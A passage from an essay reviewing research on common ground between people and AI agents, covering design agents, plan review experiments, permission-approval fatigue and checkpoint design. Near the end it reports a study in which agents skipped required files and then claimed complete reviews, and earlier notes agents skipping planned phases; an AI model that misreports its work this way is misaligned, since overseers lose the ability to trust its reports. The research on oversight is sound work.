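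After each cycle of work, the agent compared the canvas with its earlier state to check whether it had carried out its plan, but it did not record who had made each change. As a result, it sometimes misread or reversed designers' edits. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent was working and described their ideas to the researchers afterwards. In Gutwin and Greenberg's terms, the agent had no awareness of authorship, although the designers could see everything it did.

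Son and colleagues then built a second agent, CLEO, which tracks the designer's work separately. One part of the software checks what the designer changed while the agent was idle. Another separates the designer's actions from the agent's while both are working and summarises each. A third updates the agent's plan, but only if the designer's actions conflict with it or suggest a new direction. Designers can stop CLEO at any time or give it a new instruction, which it considers in its next cycle.

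Twelve designers with an average of about four years' experience used CLEO for two tasks. Two days later, they watched recordings of their sessions and explained what they had been doing. The researchers divided the sessions into 255 turns, each covering everything the agent did in response to one request, and recorded what the designer did during each turn. A designer could show more than one kind of behaviour in a turn.

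| What the designer did while CLEO worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched without intervening | 70% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69% |
| Worked alongside it or with its unfinished output | 34% |
| Gave it further spoken instructions or a new task | 27% |
| Stopped it | 7% |

The 34 per cent includes several behaviours besides editing the same object together. Some designers copied an unfinished piece and developed their own version. Others completed a step that the agent had not yet reached, or changed one element to show how they wanted similar ones to look. The figure counts turns in which any of these behaviours happened at least once, so it doesn't measure how much of the time people and the agent worked together.

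Many of these contributions had nothing to do with errors. In about 15 per cent of turns, designers acted because they wanted to see or use a result sooner. In another 10 per cent, the work was far enough along that they wanted to adjust fine details, and some found it easier to move an object than to describe the spacing they wanted. Designers acted because of poor work by the agent in 15 per cent of turns and because of a misunderstanding of the task in 11 per cent. A better agent would presumably reduce the last two figures, but people might still discover what they want by watching a design take shape.

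CLEO has to decide what each edit means, and similar edits can call for different responses. Son and colleagues recommend the following:

| What the designer does | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Changes the spacing of one element | Work out whether she wants the change only there or on similar elements too |
| Copies an unfinished section and edits the copy | Leave her copy alone and continue with the original |
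| Completes a step that the agent has not yet started | Remove that step from its remaining plan |
| Reuses part of the agent's unfinished output | Preserve that part and carry on |

These recommendations come from watching and interviewing the designers, and the study did not test them. It had no comparison group, and it analyzed what the designers did, not how accurately CLEO interpreted their edits. Together, the two studies suggest that people will work alongside an agent that tracks their changes, but the second group also had longer sessions and an improved agent, which may explain some of the difference between the groups.

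This tracking is easier on a visible canvas than in many kinds of planning. Figma can show exactly which object changed, but the organiser's phone call changes nothing that her agent can inspect. If the agent can see her calendar, it can at least notice that the talk has moved and ask whether the programme should change, but otherwise she has to tell it about the move.

### How much to show and when to interrupt

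Better awareness takes more attention, so a designer has to decide which information is worth displaying. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, offer a method that starts from the points where one party depends on the other. For each point, the designer asks whether each party can observe the relevant state of the other and of the task (observability), predict the other's actions well enough to rely on them (predictability), and influence what the other does (directability). They argue that a designer should aim for enough of these qualities to support the work, rather than as much as possible. This resembles Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion.

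Observing an agent may not be enough, as Johnson's team found with their own robot. In a 2013 competition, teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a slow connection, and one task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. Johnson's team recorded the movements of a successful grasp as a script and replayed them. The replays often failed because the robot couldn't detect whether it was holding the hose and the operator had no chance to check. The team then let the operator play the script one step at a time, with a preview of each movement. The operator could see a failure coming but could only abort the script and start again, so the team added controls for changing, repeating or skipping a step.

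In the competition, the operator used an average of ten scripts in each of the five hose runs. Half of the scripts ran without intervention. On average, the operator paused scripts nine times per run to check them and corrected seven actions. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered from all eight. The team won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. The ranking reflects the whole robot system, so it can't show how much the script controls contributed. But the sequence of designs shows what each kind of control added, and that a preview helps little if the person can't act on it.

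The more one party's work depends on the other's, the more detail it needs about that work. An earlier paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, also called *Coactive Design*, describes a pilot with twelve people in teams of two to eight. Each team had to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms in a set order, and players could see only the room they were in. About 60 per cent of what they said was about their progress or where blocks were, although they could have finished without sharing either. Progress reports dominated the conversation when the required order became more complex. The pilot was small and involved no software agents, but the pattern is plausible for them too. The organiser doesn't need to follow a search for lunch menus that affects nothing else, but she does need to know when the room is certain, because she can't give the speakers directions until then.

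People also want different amounts of detail at different times. Some designers who used CLEO wanted to see individual operations when the stakes were high, while others preferred to hear only when a larger part of the work was complete. Plover shows a short description of each action and keeps the detailed log in a drawer that the user can open. This saves reading, but users may not know to open the drawer if the description leaves out something important. For example, a user who reads only "Booked a room" would not know that the agent had changed the venue.

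A person can learn that something has changed by watching for it or by waiting for a signal. Johnson and colleagues compare this to waiting for a lift, where you can watch the doors or listen for the bell. If an agent only updates a plan on the screen, the organiser has to keep checking it. This is acceptable for routine progress, but the agent should send a signal when a change affects her own next step.

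Notifying the organiser of a change doesn't establish that she knows about it. Klein and colleagues hold that everyone in a joint activity shares responsibility for maintaining common ground, so an agent that has sent a notice still has to consider whether it got through. Asking her to click "OK" takes her time and provides only weak evidence. Her actions can be better evidence. In AtomicOrchid, two players set off for their target without pressing "accept", and the planner failed to count this as acceptance. If the organiser emails the speakers the address of the new room, the agent can conclude that she knows about the change. If she emails them the old address, the agent has good reason to interrupt her at once. An explicit reply is worth the trouble for a payment that she can't reverse.

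How disruptive a signal is depends partly on when it arrives. Gutwin and Greenberg cite a study of a financial trading room in which dealers watched their colleagues and waited to speak until someone had finished writing a ticket or swallowed a mouthful of lunch. Software can look for similar breaks, such as the end of an email or a pause between two meetings. It can hold a notice about the menu until then, but it needs to send one about the venue right away if the organiser is about to print the programme.

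Agents can also make it easier for people to interrupt them. Son and colleagues suggest that if a designer looks at the agent's work and moves her cursor towards something she can edit, the agent might finish its current operation and pause. They caution that watching alone is a poor sign that someone wants to interrupt, since people also watch to learn what an agent can do or to time their own work. Four of the twelve designers wanted to signal more explicitly, by dragging the agent's character to an object to direct its attention there or moving it away to make it work elsewhere.

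Busy people may let an agent continue even when they see a reason to step in. Four of the designers who used CLEO sometimes did so because they had their own work and correcting the agent felt like a burden. An agent therefore can't treat a lack of objections as approval, even when it knows the person is watching.

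## Whether reviewing plans works, and how to test for shared understanding

Like silence, an explicit approval can mislead an agent. Suppose the workshop agent's plan contains the line "confirm the venue". The software can record that the plan appeared on the organiser's screen and that she clicked "approve". Neither record shows that she thinks "confirm" means a phone call, while the agent is about to pay a non-refundable deposit of €2,000. To find the misunderstanding, somebody would have to ask her a question she could answer only if she understood the plan, such as how much money the agent will have spent by Friday.

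Studies of plan review usually record whether people saw a plan, what they did to it and how the task turned out, so readers have to infer how well people understood the plan.

### What happened when people edited an agent's plans

The largest controlled experiment on this question had 248 participants. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave them an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model now several generations old. The assistant wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday jobs and carried them out in a simulation. Half of the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before the work began, while the other half had to take the plan as written. Some people in each half also supervised the execution and could approve each action, comment on it or choose a different one, which made four groups of about sixty.

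The researchers chose three jobs for which the assistant's plan was sound and three for which it was flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. The researchers counted this trust as calibrated if participants trusted a plan that deserved the top grade of 5 or distrusted one that deserved a lower grade.

Average calibration was 0.50 or 0.51 in all four groups, so editing the plans did not help people judge them. Someone who trusted all six original plans would have scored 0.50, and many participants came close to doing so. In the group that could neither edit nor intervene, 79 to 90 per cent of people trusted each flawed plan, and 81 to 94 per cent trusted each sound one.

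| Job | Plan's grade as written | Average grade after people could edit it | Share whose trust matched the grade, across the four groups | Correct results when nobody intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–27% | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | 3 | 2.9 | 11–21% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 80–97% | 95% |
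| Return flight | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 82–90% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 75–85% | 6% |

Editing significantly improved only the currency plan, which put both exchanges in one step. The software turned each main step into a single action, so it skipped one of the exchanges. Splitting the step fixed this, but only 10 to 13 per cent of the people who could edit got a correct result.

All three plans that were sound to begin with got worse on average, and for the alarms this led to more wrong results. He and colleagues don't establish why. Deleting a step was the most common structural edit (394 deletions, against 183 additions), and one participant complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed". People may have removed details they thought any assistant would know, as the workshop organiser might remove a check of the guest numbers.

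Editing also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. People who edited were less confident in the plans but no better at telling which ones to doubt.

The last column of the table shows a weakness in the measure of trust. The researchers asked people about the outcome but scored their answers against the quality of the written plan. When nobody intervened, the credit card plan produced the right result 78 per cent of the time, so people had good reason to trust it, yet the study counted them as wrong. The plan for Japan earned the top grade but almost always failed, because the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people barely distinguished between the plans than that their trust was unreasonable.

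The Japan trip also shows the limits of reviewing a plan in advance. The plan was sound, so editing it would not have prevented the bad choice of itinerary. When people could intervene during the work, the success rate rose from 6 per cent to about 23. Across the whole experiment, 235 of the 717 top-grade plans led to a wrong result. Newer models would presumably execute such plans better. Participants also couldn't go back to the plan once execution had started, as users of the Cocoa document editor can, and the money in the simulation wasn't theirs.

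### Why wrong plans looked right

He et al. suspect that people trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible. Each was a tidy, numbered list that covered most of what the job required. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice" and reported finding no room for improvement. Another mostly left the plans alone because they looked fine.

A reader can quickly check whether a plan is well organised and mentions the right things. Checking whether each step will work takes more effort and sometimes requires knowledge the reader lacks. The currency plan included both exchanges, so it looked correct to anyone who read it as an ordinary instruction. To see the fault, participants had to remember from a tutorial that the software would carry out only one action per step. They had the plan in front of them but misunderstood how the software would carry it out.

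People use similar shortcuts when they review finished work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, whose interface shows a record of the agent's steps. In the first, participants and the agent had to add a pizza to an online basket, collect recipes and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the savings in ten of twelve, excluding attempts that hit technical problems or ran out of time. One participant read in the record that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

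In the second study, people used three kinds of summary to judge whether finished answers were correct. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary organised around what the task required. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. The flowchart encouraged this because it showed that the agent had taken sensible steps, but not whether it had done them properly.

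For the third study, the researchers built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster than with the original display (a difference of 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With 12 participants these estimates are rough, but the increased confidence is worrying, because an organiser who is surer of a wrong booking is less likely to phone the venue to check.

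Adding a person doesn't guarantee a better result. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarizes a 2024 analysis in which Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, particularly when making decisions. Those experiments predate today's agents, so the average can't predict how a person would do with a current model. A reviewer can improve a plan only by knowing something the planner doesn't or by noticing a fault in it. The simulated user that helped Magentic-UI so much in its developers' own test had a human-written plan for every question.

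### Approval in everyday work

Records of real use show that people treat plans differently from requests to carry out a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission to do something, such as run a command, but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. Anthropic makes the product and published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. Most of the requests were probably for harmless, routine commands, so the high approval rate partly reflects good judgement. Users may also reject a plan just to keep discussing it. Even so, the rejection rate clearly shows that they do not approve plans automatically.

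Anthropic also had a research vendor test 1,053 paid professional testers in a mock coding environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. But the decline resembles what happened in the AMBIPOM study, where experienced users checked less as they got tired. The AtomicOrchid coordinators also approved some harmful proposals quickly and without discussion.

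Developers report similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files or changing the settings of a live system. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among the 105 who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 per cent among the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Half of all respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

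Reviewing code and approving actions require different kinds of thinking. A developer can come back to code later. To approve an action, she has to predict, in the middle of other work, the effects of something that has not yet happened and may never show up in the code. Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines that changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action with little scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The figures rely on developers' memories of what they did, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be sensible.

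As users gain experience, they seem to stop approving each action and instead supervise the agent as it works. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with around 750 sessions. The share of work steps that users interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5 to 9 per cent. Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners have little reason to interrupt because they approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in this way catches only the mistakes that users notice in time.

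Some studies of professionals are more reassuring. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers at work and surveyed 99 more. When they built new features, 11 of the 13 wrote the plan themselves, revised the agent's draft or had the agent polish their own. Nine, all working in fields they knew, reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, didn't always read the code but watched the agent's decisions and tested what the program did.

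These findings are compatible with the approval figures. Developers in the first study controlled the design and the code, but the survey suggests that the same care often doesn't extend to the actions an agent takes while it works. The observed developers also knew that researchers were watching, and their attention had little time to fade in 45-minute sessions.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers set rules before giving an agent a task, planned with it, monitored it and reviewed the result. They aimed for oversight that was efficient rather than perfect, for example by taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

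Some experienced developers also take the shortcut of treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). This is risky with agents like those Liu and colleagues studied, several of which skipped planned phases. A developer may review such an agent's plan carefully, understand it completely and still be wrong about what the agent will do.

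### Four ways to measure common ground

The most direct test is to pause the work, ask the person what the agent will do next, and compare her answer with what it does. The agent can also be asked to predict the person. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) provides data for this by recording people collaborating on a task and, for each action, what they thought their partner intended and what the team was trying to achieve. Researchers can test whether a language model predicts a person's next move and, separately, the thinking behind it. A model might get the move right by recognising a common pattern, without understanding the person's reasons.

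Prediction tests can be too easy if they give credit for naming an action the partner is already carrying out. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) had language models predict the next action of a human or robot partner in a shared task. When such answers no longer received credit, accuracy at naming the type of action fell by 16 percentage points on average, or more than a third, so much of the apparent anticipation was observation. Extra shared information helped the smallest model, Llama 8B, recognise the partner's current action but not predict the next one.

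A person may also guess correctly without having read the plan. Liu and colleagues found that agents followed much of a standard bug-fixing plan even when nobody gave it to them, so a programmer could predict many of the steps from general experience. A tester can allow for this by asking the same questions of people who have never seen the plan. If a is the accuracy of people who reviewed the plan and b is the accuracy of those who didn't, then

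gain = (a − b) ÷ (1 − b)

gives the share of the possible improvement that came from the review. If the workshop's reviewers predict 80 per cent of the agent's steps and strangers predict 60 per cent, the gain is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or one half. Questions about unusual situations are more revealing than questions about the next line of a list. Almost anyone would guess that invitations come before lunch, but only someone who understood the plan could say what the agent will do if only eight people reply.

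The second test is recall. After the review, the tester takes the plan away and asks the reviewer what it contained and why. The reasons matter most, as an experiment by Monk and colleagues illustrates. Pairs solved a bank layout problem, some with a shared space for writing their report. According to a summary by Poelitz and colleagues, the shared space improved people's memory of the arguments but made no significant difference to their memory of the solutions. Monk and colleagues suggest that pairs without it made sure they agreed on the solutions, which were their main concern, but let arguments pass unless somebody objected. A reviewer of an agent's plan could easily do the same, remembering which room the agent chose but forgetting that it chose the room for wheelchair access.

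A third measure counts repairs (turns in which one side corrects a misunderstanding) and requests for clarification. Both should become rarer in established partnerships. But a falling count is ambiguous, because people also stop correcting a partner who ignores corrections.

A fourth measure is how much descriptions shorten with repeated use. In experiments from the 1960s onwards, people described abstract shapes for a partner to identify. Over several rounds, a long first description shrank to a word or two because both people had accepted a name for the shape. If the organiser and her agent begin with "the message to people who said yes but haven't told us what they eat" and end with "the diet email", the shorter phrase is evidence of common ground, provided the agent sends the right message.

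### A puzzle for a person and a language model

Poelitz and colleagues combined several of these measures in one task. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces. A Worker has 24 pieces, many of them alike, but can't see the target. The Helper describes the pieces in text messages so the Worker can recreate the pattern. After a practice puzzle, each pair solved four more with the same pieces in different arrangements, so names and habits from one puzzle could help with the next.

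Forty people did this with GPT-4.1, a model released in 2025. Half played the Helper and half the Worker. In half of the sessions, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's progress whenever the Worker sent a message. In the others, they communicated only in words. Based on earlier research on human pairs, the team expected more talk and more repairs of misunderstandings without the shared view, and better, shorter exchanges with practice.

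| Measure | With a shared view | Without a shared view |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved exactly | More | Fewer |
| Improvement in solving over the four puzzles | No significant change | No significant change |
| Words from a human Helper over time | Fell | No significant change |
| Words from GPT-4.1 as Helper over time | Little change | Fell |
| Clarifications and repairs when a person was the Helper | More | Fewer |

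The shared view clearly helped people and the model solve more puzzles. Without it, they should have needed to check more, but they checked less. Poelitz and colleagues speculate that people gave up on clarification because it never seemed to become part of what the pair knew. In one conversation, a human Worker asked "is that right?" about a piece, and the model replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went on to the next instruction. In another, a human Helper told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees. When the same piece came up in the next puzzle, the model placed it without rotating it, and the person had to repeat the correction.

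In this case, counting words alone would have made the worse collaboration look more efficient. Without the shared view, GPT-4.1 used fewer words as the puzzles went on, which would normally suggest growing common ground. But these pairs solved fewer puzzles, and the researchers attribute the drop in words to a lack of effort at grounding, such as asking for clarification.

Pairs developed some shared vocabulary, but people did most of the adapting. The model's software needed an identifier for each piece, and the model mentioned these in its messages ("ID 10"). Some participants adopted them, writing instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0", though they then had to remember or look up which number went with which pattern. The model kept using long descriptions, such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", after a person would have switched to "the checkerboard".

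The study is small, with ten people in each combination of role and view. It compared its results with published findings on human pairs instead of running human pairs on the same puzzle. It also tested only one model, which is now outdated, and Poelitz and colleagues say that other models, instructions or interfaces may produce different patterns. Later models may well remember that a piece needs rotating, and researchers can use the benchmark to check.

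### Whether mutual belief is the right aim

Poelitz and colleagues doubt that people and language models should aim for mutual belief. A model trained on human conversation can produce signs of grounding, such as repeating a person's term for something, without sharing a plan or goal with that person. These signs are useful in human conversation because they usually come from a listener who has understood. If a model is only reproducing patterns from its training, a person who relies on these signs will overestimate what she and the model share.

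Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge offers one answer, because it applies to software without assuming anything about machine minds. A designer who adopts it can check whether the agent's record contains the deadline, whether its behaviour changes when the deadline changes, and whether it will still respect the deadline next week. The model that forgot the rotation fails this test.

Behavioural tests, however, establish common ground only for the situations they cover. When a colleague acknowledges that the workshop has to end by five because of the last train, the organiser can expect him to apply that reason to cases neither of them mentioned, such as by objecting to a long dinner. An agent that passes tests about the end time might still book the dinner. People should therefore be slower to assume that common ground extends to new situations with an agent than with a colleague.

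The puzzle reflects Poelitz and colleagues' view that successful joint action is the main evidence of grounding, with words and dialogue helping to explain it.

### When an agent works for a day without supervision

The strongest practical objection to all of this is that agents now do too much for anyone to follow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models can complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. Even ordinary sessions produce a lot to read. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, found that across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each user instruction led on average to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. At 240 words a minute, that takes ten minutes to read, and code takes longer than prose. In the survey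 by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with their agents.

The objection is right about individual steps, but Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion doesn't require people to follow every one. For a long job, meeting the criterion could mean agreeing on the goal, the limits the agent must respect and when it will stop to check. The organiser doesn't need to see the agent compare forty caterers if she and the agent both know the budget, the allergies and the date she has to approve the contract.

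People already divide the work roughly this way. In the sessions that Anthropic analysed, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Sharing the goal well also seems to matter. Among sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value, novices at the task had a confirmed success in 15 per cent, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people with at least intermediate knowledge of the subject. However, a language model made all these classifications by reading transcripts, and experts may differ from novices in more than how clearly they state a goal.

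The survey results are consistent with this. Developers' most common reasons for interrupting an agent were that it had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had asked for (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent had stepped in to stop a risky command. When asked what would make them give agents more independence, 59 per cent of those who answered mentioned limits on what an agent may do, a clearer view of its actions or a way to undo them. These answers show what developers want, but the survey didn't test whether agreeing on goals or limits in advance reduces failures. In the Plan Mode study, earlier agreement on requirements did not produce noticeably different workbooks.

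Checkpoints depend on accurate information about the work so far, and an agent's own report may not supply it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents review jobs with required files. In 67.9 per cent of runs, they left at least one of these files completely unread. Between 59 and 96 per cent of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents were also more likely to miss planted defects in runs where they overclaimed. At a checkpoint, a list of the contracts the agent opened, compiled by ordinary software, is therefore more useful to the organiser than the agent's statement that it has reviewed them all. Only 20 per cent of the surveyed developers said they log or audit their agents' actions.

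Checkpoints also compete for attention, which is the main reason for matching them to the stakes. A check is worth roughly

p × d × L

where p is the chance that something is wrong, d is the chance that the person notices and L is the loss if she doesn't. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent is about to pay the €2,000 deposit for the wrong date. If the organiser is as alert as the testers early in their sessions (d = 0.17), the check is worth €17. If she has already answered fifty other requests and is down to their later rate of 0.05, it is worth €5. With the same 5 per cent chance of a mistake in an order for €40 of name badges, even an alert check is worth only 34 cents, which is less than a minute of her time. The testers' rates come from an artificial task, but the calculation shows why a trivial request can cost more than the seconds it takes to answer.

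People don't seem to adjust their oversight of agents to the stakes without prompting. In the same survey, 65 per cent of developers said they wanted an agent to check with them before it changes critical or security-sensitive code. But differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as writing documentation or handling security, accounted for only 2.1 per cent. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers. Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve actions without close review (70 per cent against 43 per cent), even after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much they used agents. Heavy workloads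 might explain part of this, and the survey can't show whether the knowledge or the habit came first.
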